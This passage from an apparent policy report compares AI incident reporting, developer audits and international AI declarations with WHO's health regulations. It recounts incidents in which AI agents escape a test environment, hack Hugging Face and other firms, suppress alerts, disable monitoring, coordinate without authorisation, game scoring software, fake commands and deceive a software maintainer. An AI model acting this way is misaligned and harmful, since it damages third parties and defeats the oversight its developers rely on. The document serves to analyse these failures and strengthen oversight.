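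| 20 July: agents have broken into Hugging Face | Report | Disputed |

A report in May would have come more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have prevented the attack, since a state office would have had to understand the warning and persuade OpenAI to act on it. A wider duty would also have failed if the team that noticed the agent had not told whoever files reports. The IHR address this problem by requiring health workers to pass reports upward and by naming one office to notify WHO. An AI law could similarly require staff who see a model bypass its restrictions to tell a named officer, and the reporting deadline would run from when that officer learns of it.

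None of the deadlines would have sped up OpenAI's first announcement, which came on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August. The announcement also contained far more information than California's form requires. Mandatory reporting matters more for incidents that a company would rather not announce or has not recognised as important.

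### The cost of a wider test

If developers must report events that might be dangerous, they will file more reports, and most will be about events that turn out to be harmless. Before the Hugging Face breach, METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as unusual and potentially dangerous, developers would file reports constantly.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that all developers together notice 1,000 odd events a year, and ten of them reveal a serious danger. A fairly precise test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. The agency then gets about 59 reports a year, or roughly one a week, and about one in seven concerns a serious danger. If a vaguer test catches the same nine but wrongly flags 20 percent of the harmless events, the agency gets 207 reports, and only one in 23 concerns a serious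 danger.

A small expert staff could handle the first case, and possibly the second. Disease surveillance works with similar odds. Only about one in 13 of the Ebola signals that WHO followed up in mid-2026 proved real. But WHO's staff can usually rule out Ebola with a laboratory test. There is no comparable test for whether a model's odd behaviour is a sign of something worse, so assessing each AI report would take more judgement.

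The burden on the developer depends mainly on what the report must contain and who sees it. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring short reports for a wide range of events and more demanding ones for a narrower range. They would also let an agency revise the list of reportable events by regulation, since events that are surprising now may be familiar in a year. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could go into periodic reports, with rapid notice only for the most severe. Periodic reporting would have been too slow for this breach, because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and other companies needed to know quickly what to look for.

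### Other disclosures in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several such incidents that became public within a few months.

| Incident | Who made it public or confirmed it | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site | OpenAI | 20 July |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
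| Claude models break into outside systems in four cases | Anthropic, which makes them | 30 July to 9 September |
| A Meta model hacks another company during a test | Meta | By August |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | Google | September |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website in May | The news agency Reuters | September |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real software project in a UK government test in July | UK AI Security Institute | Detailed account in October |

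In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, and warned that the others' silence did not mean they had none. By September, Meta and Google had confirmed incidents too. Publicity about one breach may have led other companies to search their own records or made it less embarrassing to come forward. Either would be encouraging, but disclosure still depended on companies being willing to report incidents or on someone else finding out. A company that has announced nothing may have had no incidents, missed them or kept them quiet.

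The delays ranged from days to months. Hugging Face published about three days after the main intrusion, and OpenAI five days after that. The German incident became public after about four months, through journalists. The UK institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its detailed account about three months after its test, though Anthropic had mentioned the incident by early September. Some of that time was justified, because the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved as it did. A short early notice followed by a full report would have allowed both prompt disclosure and a careful investigation.

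SB 53 required none of the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Mission Local and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Whether the Anthropic cases were reportable depended largely on the word "deceptive". Anthropic found in its September assessment that its models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted signs that their targets were real, but had not tried to conceal anything. So a model that openly breaks into a stranger's computer does not cause a reportable incident under the fourth category unless someone gets hurt.

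In the UK test, the model deceived the person who maintained the software, using fake accounts to put pressure on them. But the law's definition covers only deception against the model's developer, Anthropic. An official applying it literally would probably have to exclude the incident, even though both the attack and the deception targeted an outsider.

### No one can demand an answer

When WHO asks a country to verify a report, the country must send a first reply within 24 hours. No public body can send AI developers a comparable request. On 16 July, it was publicly known that an unidentified AI system had hacked a major platform. Only a handful of companies trained models capable of this, but no agency was responsible for asking them whether the system was theirs.

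The first half of WHO's procedure, collecting unofficial reports, has counterparts in AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. The monitor listed the breach on 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward, as *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), but the OECD had no power to question anyone. In California, members of the public can file reports through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The emergency office may review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no 24-hour procedure for verifying them with the developer.

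If OpenAI had received a request on 16 July, it might have replied in good faith that it knew of no involvement, because it had not yet connected its agents to the attack. But to answer responsibly it would have had to search its logs, which could have revealed the agents' activity before the alert of 19 July. A dated answer on record would also have helped to establish later what the company knew, which the METR investigation did not cover.

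In the following weeks several people tried to get answers without such a power. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a press event on 23 July because the investigation was still under way, and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. Members of Congress demanded key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which was for internal use only. An error like this is a reason to have a formal channel through which officials can ask questions before they make accusations.

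OpenAI published a detailed technical report five weeks after its first announcement, and the public learned a great deal from it. But the company decided when to publish, and the report covered only the topics it had agreed to cover. WHO has a similar weakness, as the Irkutsk case showed. An AI agency could have stronger powers than WHO, because a government can order a company on its territory to hand over documents. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers for this reason. The agency would still have the same problem as WHO across borders, since a developer in one country could ignore questions from another country.

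### Whether the lawsuit punishes disclosure

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

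Part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that the complaint cites an early October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another AI company might reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is risky. OpenAI complained that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting was mostly voluntary, companies that shared information would face more scrutiny than those that did not.

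The suit resembles the travel bans against South Africa, except that South Africa had done nothing to create the Omicron variant, while OpenAI built the models, removed their safeguards for the test and ran the environment from which they escaped. Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI would probably have faced a harsher case if it had stayed silent and investigators had later traced the attack to it. As with travel bans, the incentive to report depends on how much better others treat a company that comes forward than one that gets caught. No concealed case has reached a court yet, so nobody knows how large that difference is.

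A law could protect reporting without excusing the conduct reported. For example, it could bar courts from using a prompt report of an incident as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving prosecutors free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a developer could then run a reckless test and escape liability by reporting it. Confidentiality also helps, but only partly. Although California already exempts its reports from public records requests, the state may share them with others in government, so a company may still worry about who will see them.

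### The case against broad duties

A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture every security incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, because AI companies suffer ordinary break-ins and software faults like any other business, and the office gains nothing from hearing about all of them. But it doesn't explain why the law should exclude cases where an AI system hacks another company on its own.

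Cost is another objection. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who argues that wider duties could protect established firms from smaller rivals that can't afford the staff and technology. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025. This objection is stronger against a duty to monitor models throughout training, which needs engineers and computing power, than against a duty to send the state a few paragraphs. But a company that does little monitoring will find few incidents to report.

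That connection creates the most serious problem with broad duties. If a company must report whatever it finds, it can reduce its burden by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered by risk assessments would encourage companies to skip the assessments or do them badly, unless the law also set a minimum standard for them. Travel bans may similarly discourage governments from looking for outbreaks. The IHR combine the duty to notify with a duty to detect. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it does not say how thorough the assessments must be.

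Early reports can also do damage. OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and publishing the details before those companies had fixed them would have helped criminals. Writing a long report in the first days also takes time from the people trying to stop the incident. Both are reasons to require a short confidential notice first and the details later, but they are weak reasons to require no notice.

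Finally, a report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. A state emergency office has few AI specialists and no authority over national security. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use, so an office in Illinois could hold a warning that federal officials could act on but don't know about. WHO's advantage is that it hears from nearly every country and can tell the others, which matters more than its power.

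### Attempts to change the law

On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, as The Next Web reports.

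The word "could" would move California towards a test of possible danger. The definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, but it would still be narrow. When the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, no third party's confidential information was necessarily at risk. The events of late May might also have fallen outside the definition, since an agent that reaches the open internet has not yet threatened anyone in particular. OpenAI's wording fits the breach that had already embarrassed the company better than it fits the earlier warning signs. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI nevertheless welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

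Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a possible safety incident, even if no one was hurt. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did, much as it could under SB 53. SB 1047's outside audits might have made more difference, by exposing the weak test environment before the breach.

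OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment to the definition is known to have passed. In late October state lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). On 7 December lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). None of the bills has become law. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027, but the state uses California's definition, so the deadline will bring faster reports of the same narrow set of events.

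## Self-assessment and outside evaluation of AI developers

AI developers publish a good deal about their safety work, but unlike states in the SPAR, they do not grade it on a common scale. Outsiders have documented companies weakening their promises and not disclosing important practices. Nobody has yet measured how much higher a developer rates its own safety than a well-informed outsider would.

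### What developers report about themselves

A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, often called a system card, describes one model's capabilities and limits and the tests the developer ran on it. Since February 2025, organisations have also been able to answer the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 group of large democracies. California's SB 53 also requires a confidential report to the state.

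| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Anyone | Anyone can criticise the text, but only insiders and invited guests can see whether staff follow it |
| Model report | The developer | Anyone | Outsiders can repeat some tests once the model is on sale |
| Hiroshima report | The organisation | Anyone | Readers can compare it with other public information |
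| Summary of risks from internal use | A large developer | California's emergency office | The office, which receives a summary and not the assessment itself |

A developer that writes its own safety framework decides what counts as passing and can revise the framework whenever it likes. A government that falls short of the core capacities in Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations can't rewrite the annex by itself. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, and the institute urges Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish full ones. The institute found that the existing frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI,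 for example, company leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety.

The Hiroshima questionnaire comes closer to a common form. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its questions follow the 11 actions in a G7 code of conduct and cover topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The first round produced 25 reports. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by a civil society group, still counted 25 organisations on 4 May 2026, so participation had apparently stalled. On 28 May the OECD launched a streamlined version mainly for small and medium-sized firms (OECD (2026)). This may well bring in more reports, but it won't reveal much more about the few companies that train the most capable models. The answers also describe policies, which makes them hard to score.

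California's summaries cover how companies use their models internally, which is the area outsiders know least about. Cal OES quotes a clause that lets the developer replace the usual three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. An official who reads only a summary can't tell what the full assessment left out, and the public sees neither document.

### What outsiders get to see

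Government testers, a research nonprofit and a panel of academics and advocates have all reviewed developers, and commercial auditors are about to.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before their release. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had already assessed four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will provide for auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed this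 set of voluntary pledges on 29 September 2026.

| Review | What reviewers see | Company's consent | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests | Models before release | Needed | Government body | The White House has kept its evaluation framework private |
| METR's four-company pilot | The best internal models, their unedited reasoning and other non-public information | Needed, and a company could leave silently | Companies could not veto the report | Public, with redactions by companies |
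| METR's July investigation | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Needed | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | Public, with redactions by OpenAI |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and a voluntary survey | Not needed | Seven outside reviewers | Average grades public, each reviewer's grades confidential |
| Accord auditors | Not specified | Needed | The company hires the auditor | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |

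*US to assess new AI models before their release* (The Star, 2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships build on Biden-era agreements that the Trump administration renegotiated. In August the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through a framework for evaluating models but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A government has good reason to hide its test questions from developers, who could train models to pass them. That reason does not justify withholding the framework from the public when some of the companies had already seen it.

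In a pilot that went deeper than earlier reviews, METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down. METR published the report in May, and about seven weeks later some 1,200 OpenAI agents were coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this didn't quite match METR's description, but the warning was broadly right. One such case is weak evidence that outside reviews can predict trouble, though the JEE had even less evidence of this after COVID-19.

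METR acknowledges that any of the companies could have withdrawn for any reason without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR pushed back only on redactions it considered important. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, which also give it model access for other research.

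The July investigation shows how much an outside review depends on the sample the company provides. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, for two days. It gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI let them return twice and added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. They learned only on the third visit, after the review had been scheduled to end, that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, and not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought.

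Even after six days, the investigators had less access than METR thinks such work requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the requirements: running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI provided transcripts and conversations with staff, but it had deactivated the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary under the same title that the scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. A regulator would probably care most about the safeguards and the plans to fix them.

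According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, but readers could easily have taken one report as confirmation of the other.

### The auditors under the Accord

The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

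The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor commitment by signing a contract on 31 December.

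The Accord also does not specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different rigour. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope or might have helped design the controls it is examining. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter accreditation would benefit her business, but the gap she describes is clear from the Accord's text. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the signatories also announced no means of enforcing the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding".

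The Accord gives each signatory an internal team and an outside reviewer that examine the same controls. No other arrangement does that at six large companies at once. The companies haven't announced the terms that will determine whether anyone can compare the teams' and reviewers' findings.

### Promises and what became of them

The most systematic study of company pledges covers an earlier White House agreement, under which 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole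 group settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

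Companies did worst on protecting model weights against theft. Wang and colleagues report two averages for this commitment, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower one is consistent with their other results. The commitment has three items. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three items, so the companies together earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 21 percent.

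A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so companies did not necessarily break 47 percent of their promises. On most items, they had never promised to publish any evidence, and a firm with excellent security might have good reason to say nothing about it. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The scores also don't show whether the pledges caused the companies' behavior, because companies may have done many of these things without any pledge. The study does show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

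The AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct, with 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers grade companies against absolute standards, and the institute averages the grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, the results were these:

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
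| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered the previous survey but not this one, dropped from fourth to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may improve the grade, since it gives reviewers more to credit and is one of the indicators. The institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are true. Its reviewers choose their own weights, and one of them leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The ranking of the companies is probably more informative than their letter grades.

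The reviewers also documented that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. A company can argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, which may be right but was just as true when the companies made the pledges. Because each company revised its own framework, it can still comply with it after removing the part that would have been hardest to keep. This fits the point made by Downs and his colleagues that shallower commitments are easier to keep.

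METR and the New York Times each changed what the public knew about OpenAI. In July the company said its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get a test's answers. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. The correction is modest, but it matters to anyone designing the next test. The New York Times obtained company e-mails and published a more damaging report. According to Duball's summary, it showed that OpenAI had disregarded its own staff's security concerns months before the breach. Outsiders would not have learned this from a framework or model report.

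SPAR and JEE scores can be compared directly because two parties scored the same capacity in the same year on nearly the same scale. The evidence on AI developers doesn't allow such a comparison. Wang and colleagues had no company self-scores to compare with their own scores, the Index has none either, and METR produced no scores.

### Does the lesson from health carry over?

States rated themselves higher than outside experts did, though the gap later narrowed. It is a reasonable guess that AI developers would overrate themselves too, since they face commercial pressure that a health ministry does not. However, the size of the gap among states cannot be used to estimate its size among companies.

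The JEE's weaknesses apply more clearly to evaluations of AI developers. CAISI's tests, both METR reviews and the Accord's audits need the consent of whoever is under review, as a JEE does. Unlike host countries in a JEE, developers had no formal say in METR's conclusions, but they could influence them by agreeing the scope, selecting data and redacting. The Index and the study by Wang and colleagues avoid these problems because they don't require consent, but they cover almost nothing that the companies have not chosen to publish.

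The countries that volunteered for the JEE were mainly poorer ones, which could use a list of their weaknesses to raise money. METR's pilot, the closest review of AI developers so far, instead drew Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies with the best grades in the Index. The Index gives credit for outside testing, which partly explains the overlap. Unlike poorer countries, developers have no donors to reward them for admitting weaknesses. Publishing the names of developers that decline review would put some pressure on them, and making review a condition of selling to governments would put more.

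### A possible comparison for AI

The six signatories of the Accord could run a comparison like the one between SPAR and JEE without a new law. They have promised an internal team and an outside reviewer, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The following design is an illustration that nobody has adopted.

1. The companies and outside experts agree on a form with 20 indicators, each with five levels. A government institute has the last word on the wording, so that the companies don't set their own exam.
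2. Each company's internal team scores all 20 and files the result with the institute on a fixed date.
3. The institute then draws eight indicators by lot for each company and sends assessors whom the company did not choose. A common fund pays them. They read documents, interview staff and run practical tests, and they don't see the company's scores until they have handed in their own.
4. The company may correct errors of fact and publish a dissent, but it can't change a score.
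5. The institute publishes both sets of scores, says where it withheld details, and names any company that pulls out.

One indicator might be how the company notices an agent that has bypassed its restrictions:

| Score | What the company must have |
|---|---|
| 20 | No regular monitoring |
| 40 | Logs, which staff read only after something has gone wrong |
| 60 | Automatic alerts for most internal agents, and a named officer who should receive them |
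| 80 | A test within the past year in which a planted violation reached that officer within a day |
| 100 | The same result when outsiders ran the test without warning |

A company with good software could honestly give itself a score of 60. Outside assessors could justify a 40 if they planted a violation and found that the engineers who saw it told nobody, much as OpenAI's leaders did not hear about the message board in time. Without a practical test, assessors could repeat the mistake of the DRC's JEE, which praised an alert system that later failed.

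In the health comparison, all the self-scores came from years with a visit, and states may have rated themselves more modestly because they expected one. The lottery would reduce this problem because a company would submit its answers before learning which ones would be checked. The company would still know that some check was coming, so the institute should also collect one round of self-scores a year before the first visits. If scores fell between the two rounds, that would suggest that expecting a visit makes companies rate themselves more modestly.

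Results from only six companies would be rough. If the gaps between self-scores and outside scores had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the average gap across 48 comparisons, eight indicators at each of six companies, would have a margin of error of 1.96 × 25 / √48, or about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 20-point gap, like the one among states in 2016–2017, but not a 6-point gap, like the most recent one. For a single company the margin would be about 17 points, too wide to rank companies. The true margins would be wider, because a company that overrates itself on one indicator probably does so on others.

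Outside evaluators also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially differed on about a quarter of the items, even though these were simple yes-or-no questions about public documents. A second outside team should therefore score a few of the same indicators. If two outside teams' scores typically differ by 15 points, a 10-point gap between a company's score and one team's score means little.

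Outside reviews of AI developers would have to be much more frequent than Joint External Evaluations (JEEs). METR planned to repeat its pilot within the same year, and Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. A yearly visit seems a sensible minimum.

### Objections to letting outsiders in

Developers know their systems better than any outside assessor. President Trump made a similar point in defending self-policing, telling reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The July investigation partly supports his point. There were more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, and three people could not read them all in six days. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. External scores can also be too low when a company keeps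 bad records, as happens with poor health ministries. These are good reasons to give assessors more time and to let the company correct factual errors, but weaker reasons to rely on the company alone, because the staff who know most work for the people whose decisions are under review.

Security is a more serious objection. Someone who can run an unreleased model, or who knows how a company guards its weights, could leak something that a criminal or a foreign government would pay for. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weight security could undermine it. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of their three items on the subject, so the others could have said more. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, read unredacted transcripts there, and published no more than thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. A public score with a confidential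 explanation would reveal even less. The risk still limits how many people can take part, which strengthens the case for a small pool of vetted assessors over an open market of auditors.

Unlike laboratories, models may also behave differently when they expect to be tested. The agents in the July incident wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and many therefore worked on ways to make cheating look legitimate. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run, although every case METR found was a small trial and easy to spot. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for its analysis, and could not rule out that the model sometimes misled METR's staff.

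A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, so a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence than it looks, whoever runs the test. Assessors can reduce this problem by comparing test results with logs of ordinary work, and by keeping those logs where agents can't edit them. They can also give more weight to evidence about the company than to evidence about the model, such as whether engineers pass on alerts and how many hours an alert takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a run. Neither depends on whether the model believes it is being tested.

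## International AI commitments and how they could be verified

By December 2026, no worldwide agreement required governments to tell others about a dangerous AI incident or to let them check their data centres. Governments had signed several declarations on AI safety. The United States and China, where most leading frontier developers are based, both joined the first and vaguest declaration, but neither country joined either of the two most specific.

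### The declarations

| Date | Document | Who joined | Most concrete content |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A wish to keep working together on identifying risks |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first | Each company publishes a safety framework by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | General aims, such as open and inclusive AI |
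| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | A request to explore an international institution |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | At least six countries, and about ten companies | Publication of test results in a standard format |

None of these documents is legally binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets states exclude national security, and does not require them to report AI incidents to each other.

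The Seoul commitments most resemble the IHR's deadline for core capacities because they set a date. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, were among the 16 companies that promised a framework by February 2025. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish full frameworks. As with the IHR, missing the deadline had no formal consequence.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president released on 21 September, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider an institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The signatories make no commitments themselves. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan,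 India, South Korea and France among the countries that had not signed at the launch, but cautions that not signing is different from opposing the idea. France hosted the next declaration seven weeks later.

### The Paris Call

Two government lists of the countries that signed the Paris Call on 9 November differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page notes that the text was still open to new endorsements, so the longer list is probably more recent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Google, Meta, China and the United States are on neither, although *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*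 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting.

President Emmanuel Macron announced afterwards that everyone had committed to sharing alerts better after serious incidents, but the text is weaker. The signatories declare themselves committed to early warning in general, but they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Unlike Article 6 of the IHR, the text sets no deadline, gives no test for which events count and names no office to receive the alerts. The Paris Call is ambitious on one point, because it covers "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as harm itself. Those words would fit what OpenAI staff saw in late May 2026, when an agent reached the internet without permission.

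Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves the decision largely to them. All signatories promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds nothing in a country without such standards. Governments promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

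By late 2027 it should be possible to check whether the standard-format results and the whistleblower channels exist. Breaches of most of the other promises would be hard to prove. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification in a list of urgent priorities, while the Canadian text omits the word. The commitments include no procedure for signatories to check on each other.

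More powerful states joined when the text required less, as Downs and his colleagues would predict. But the American government also changed between Bletchley and Paris, so the difference in what the texts required may not be the main reason.

### The Secretary-General's request

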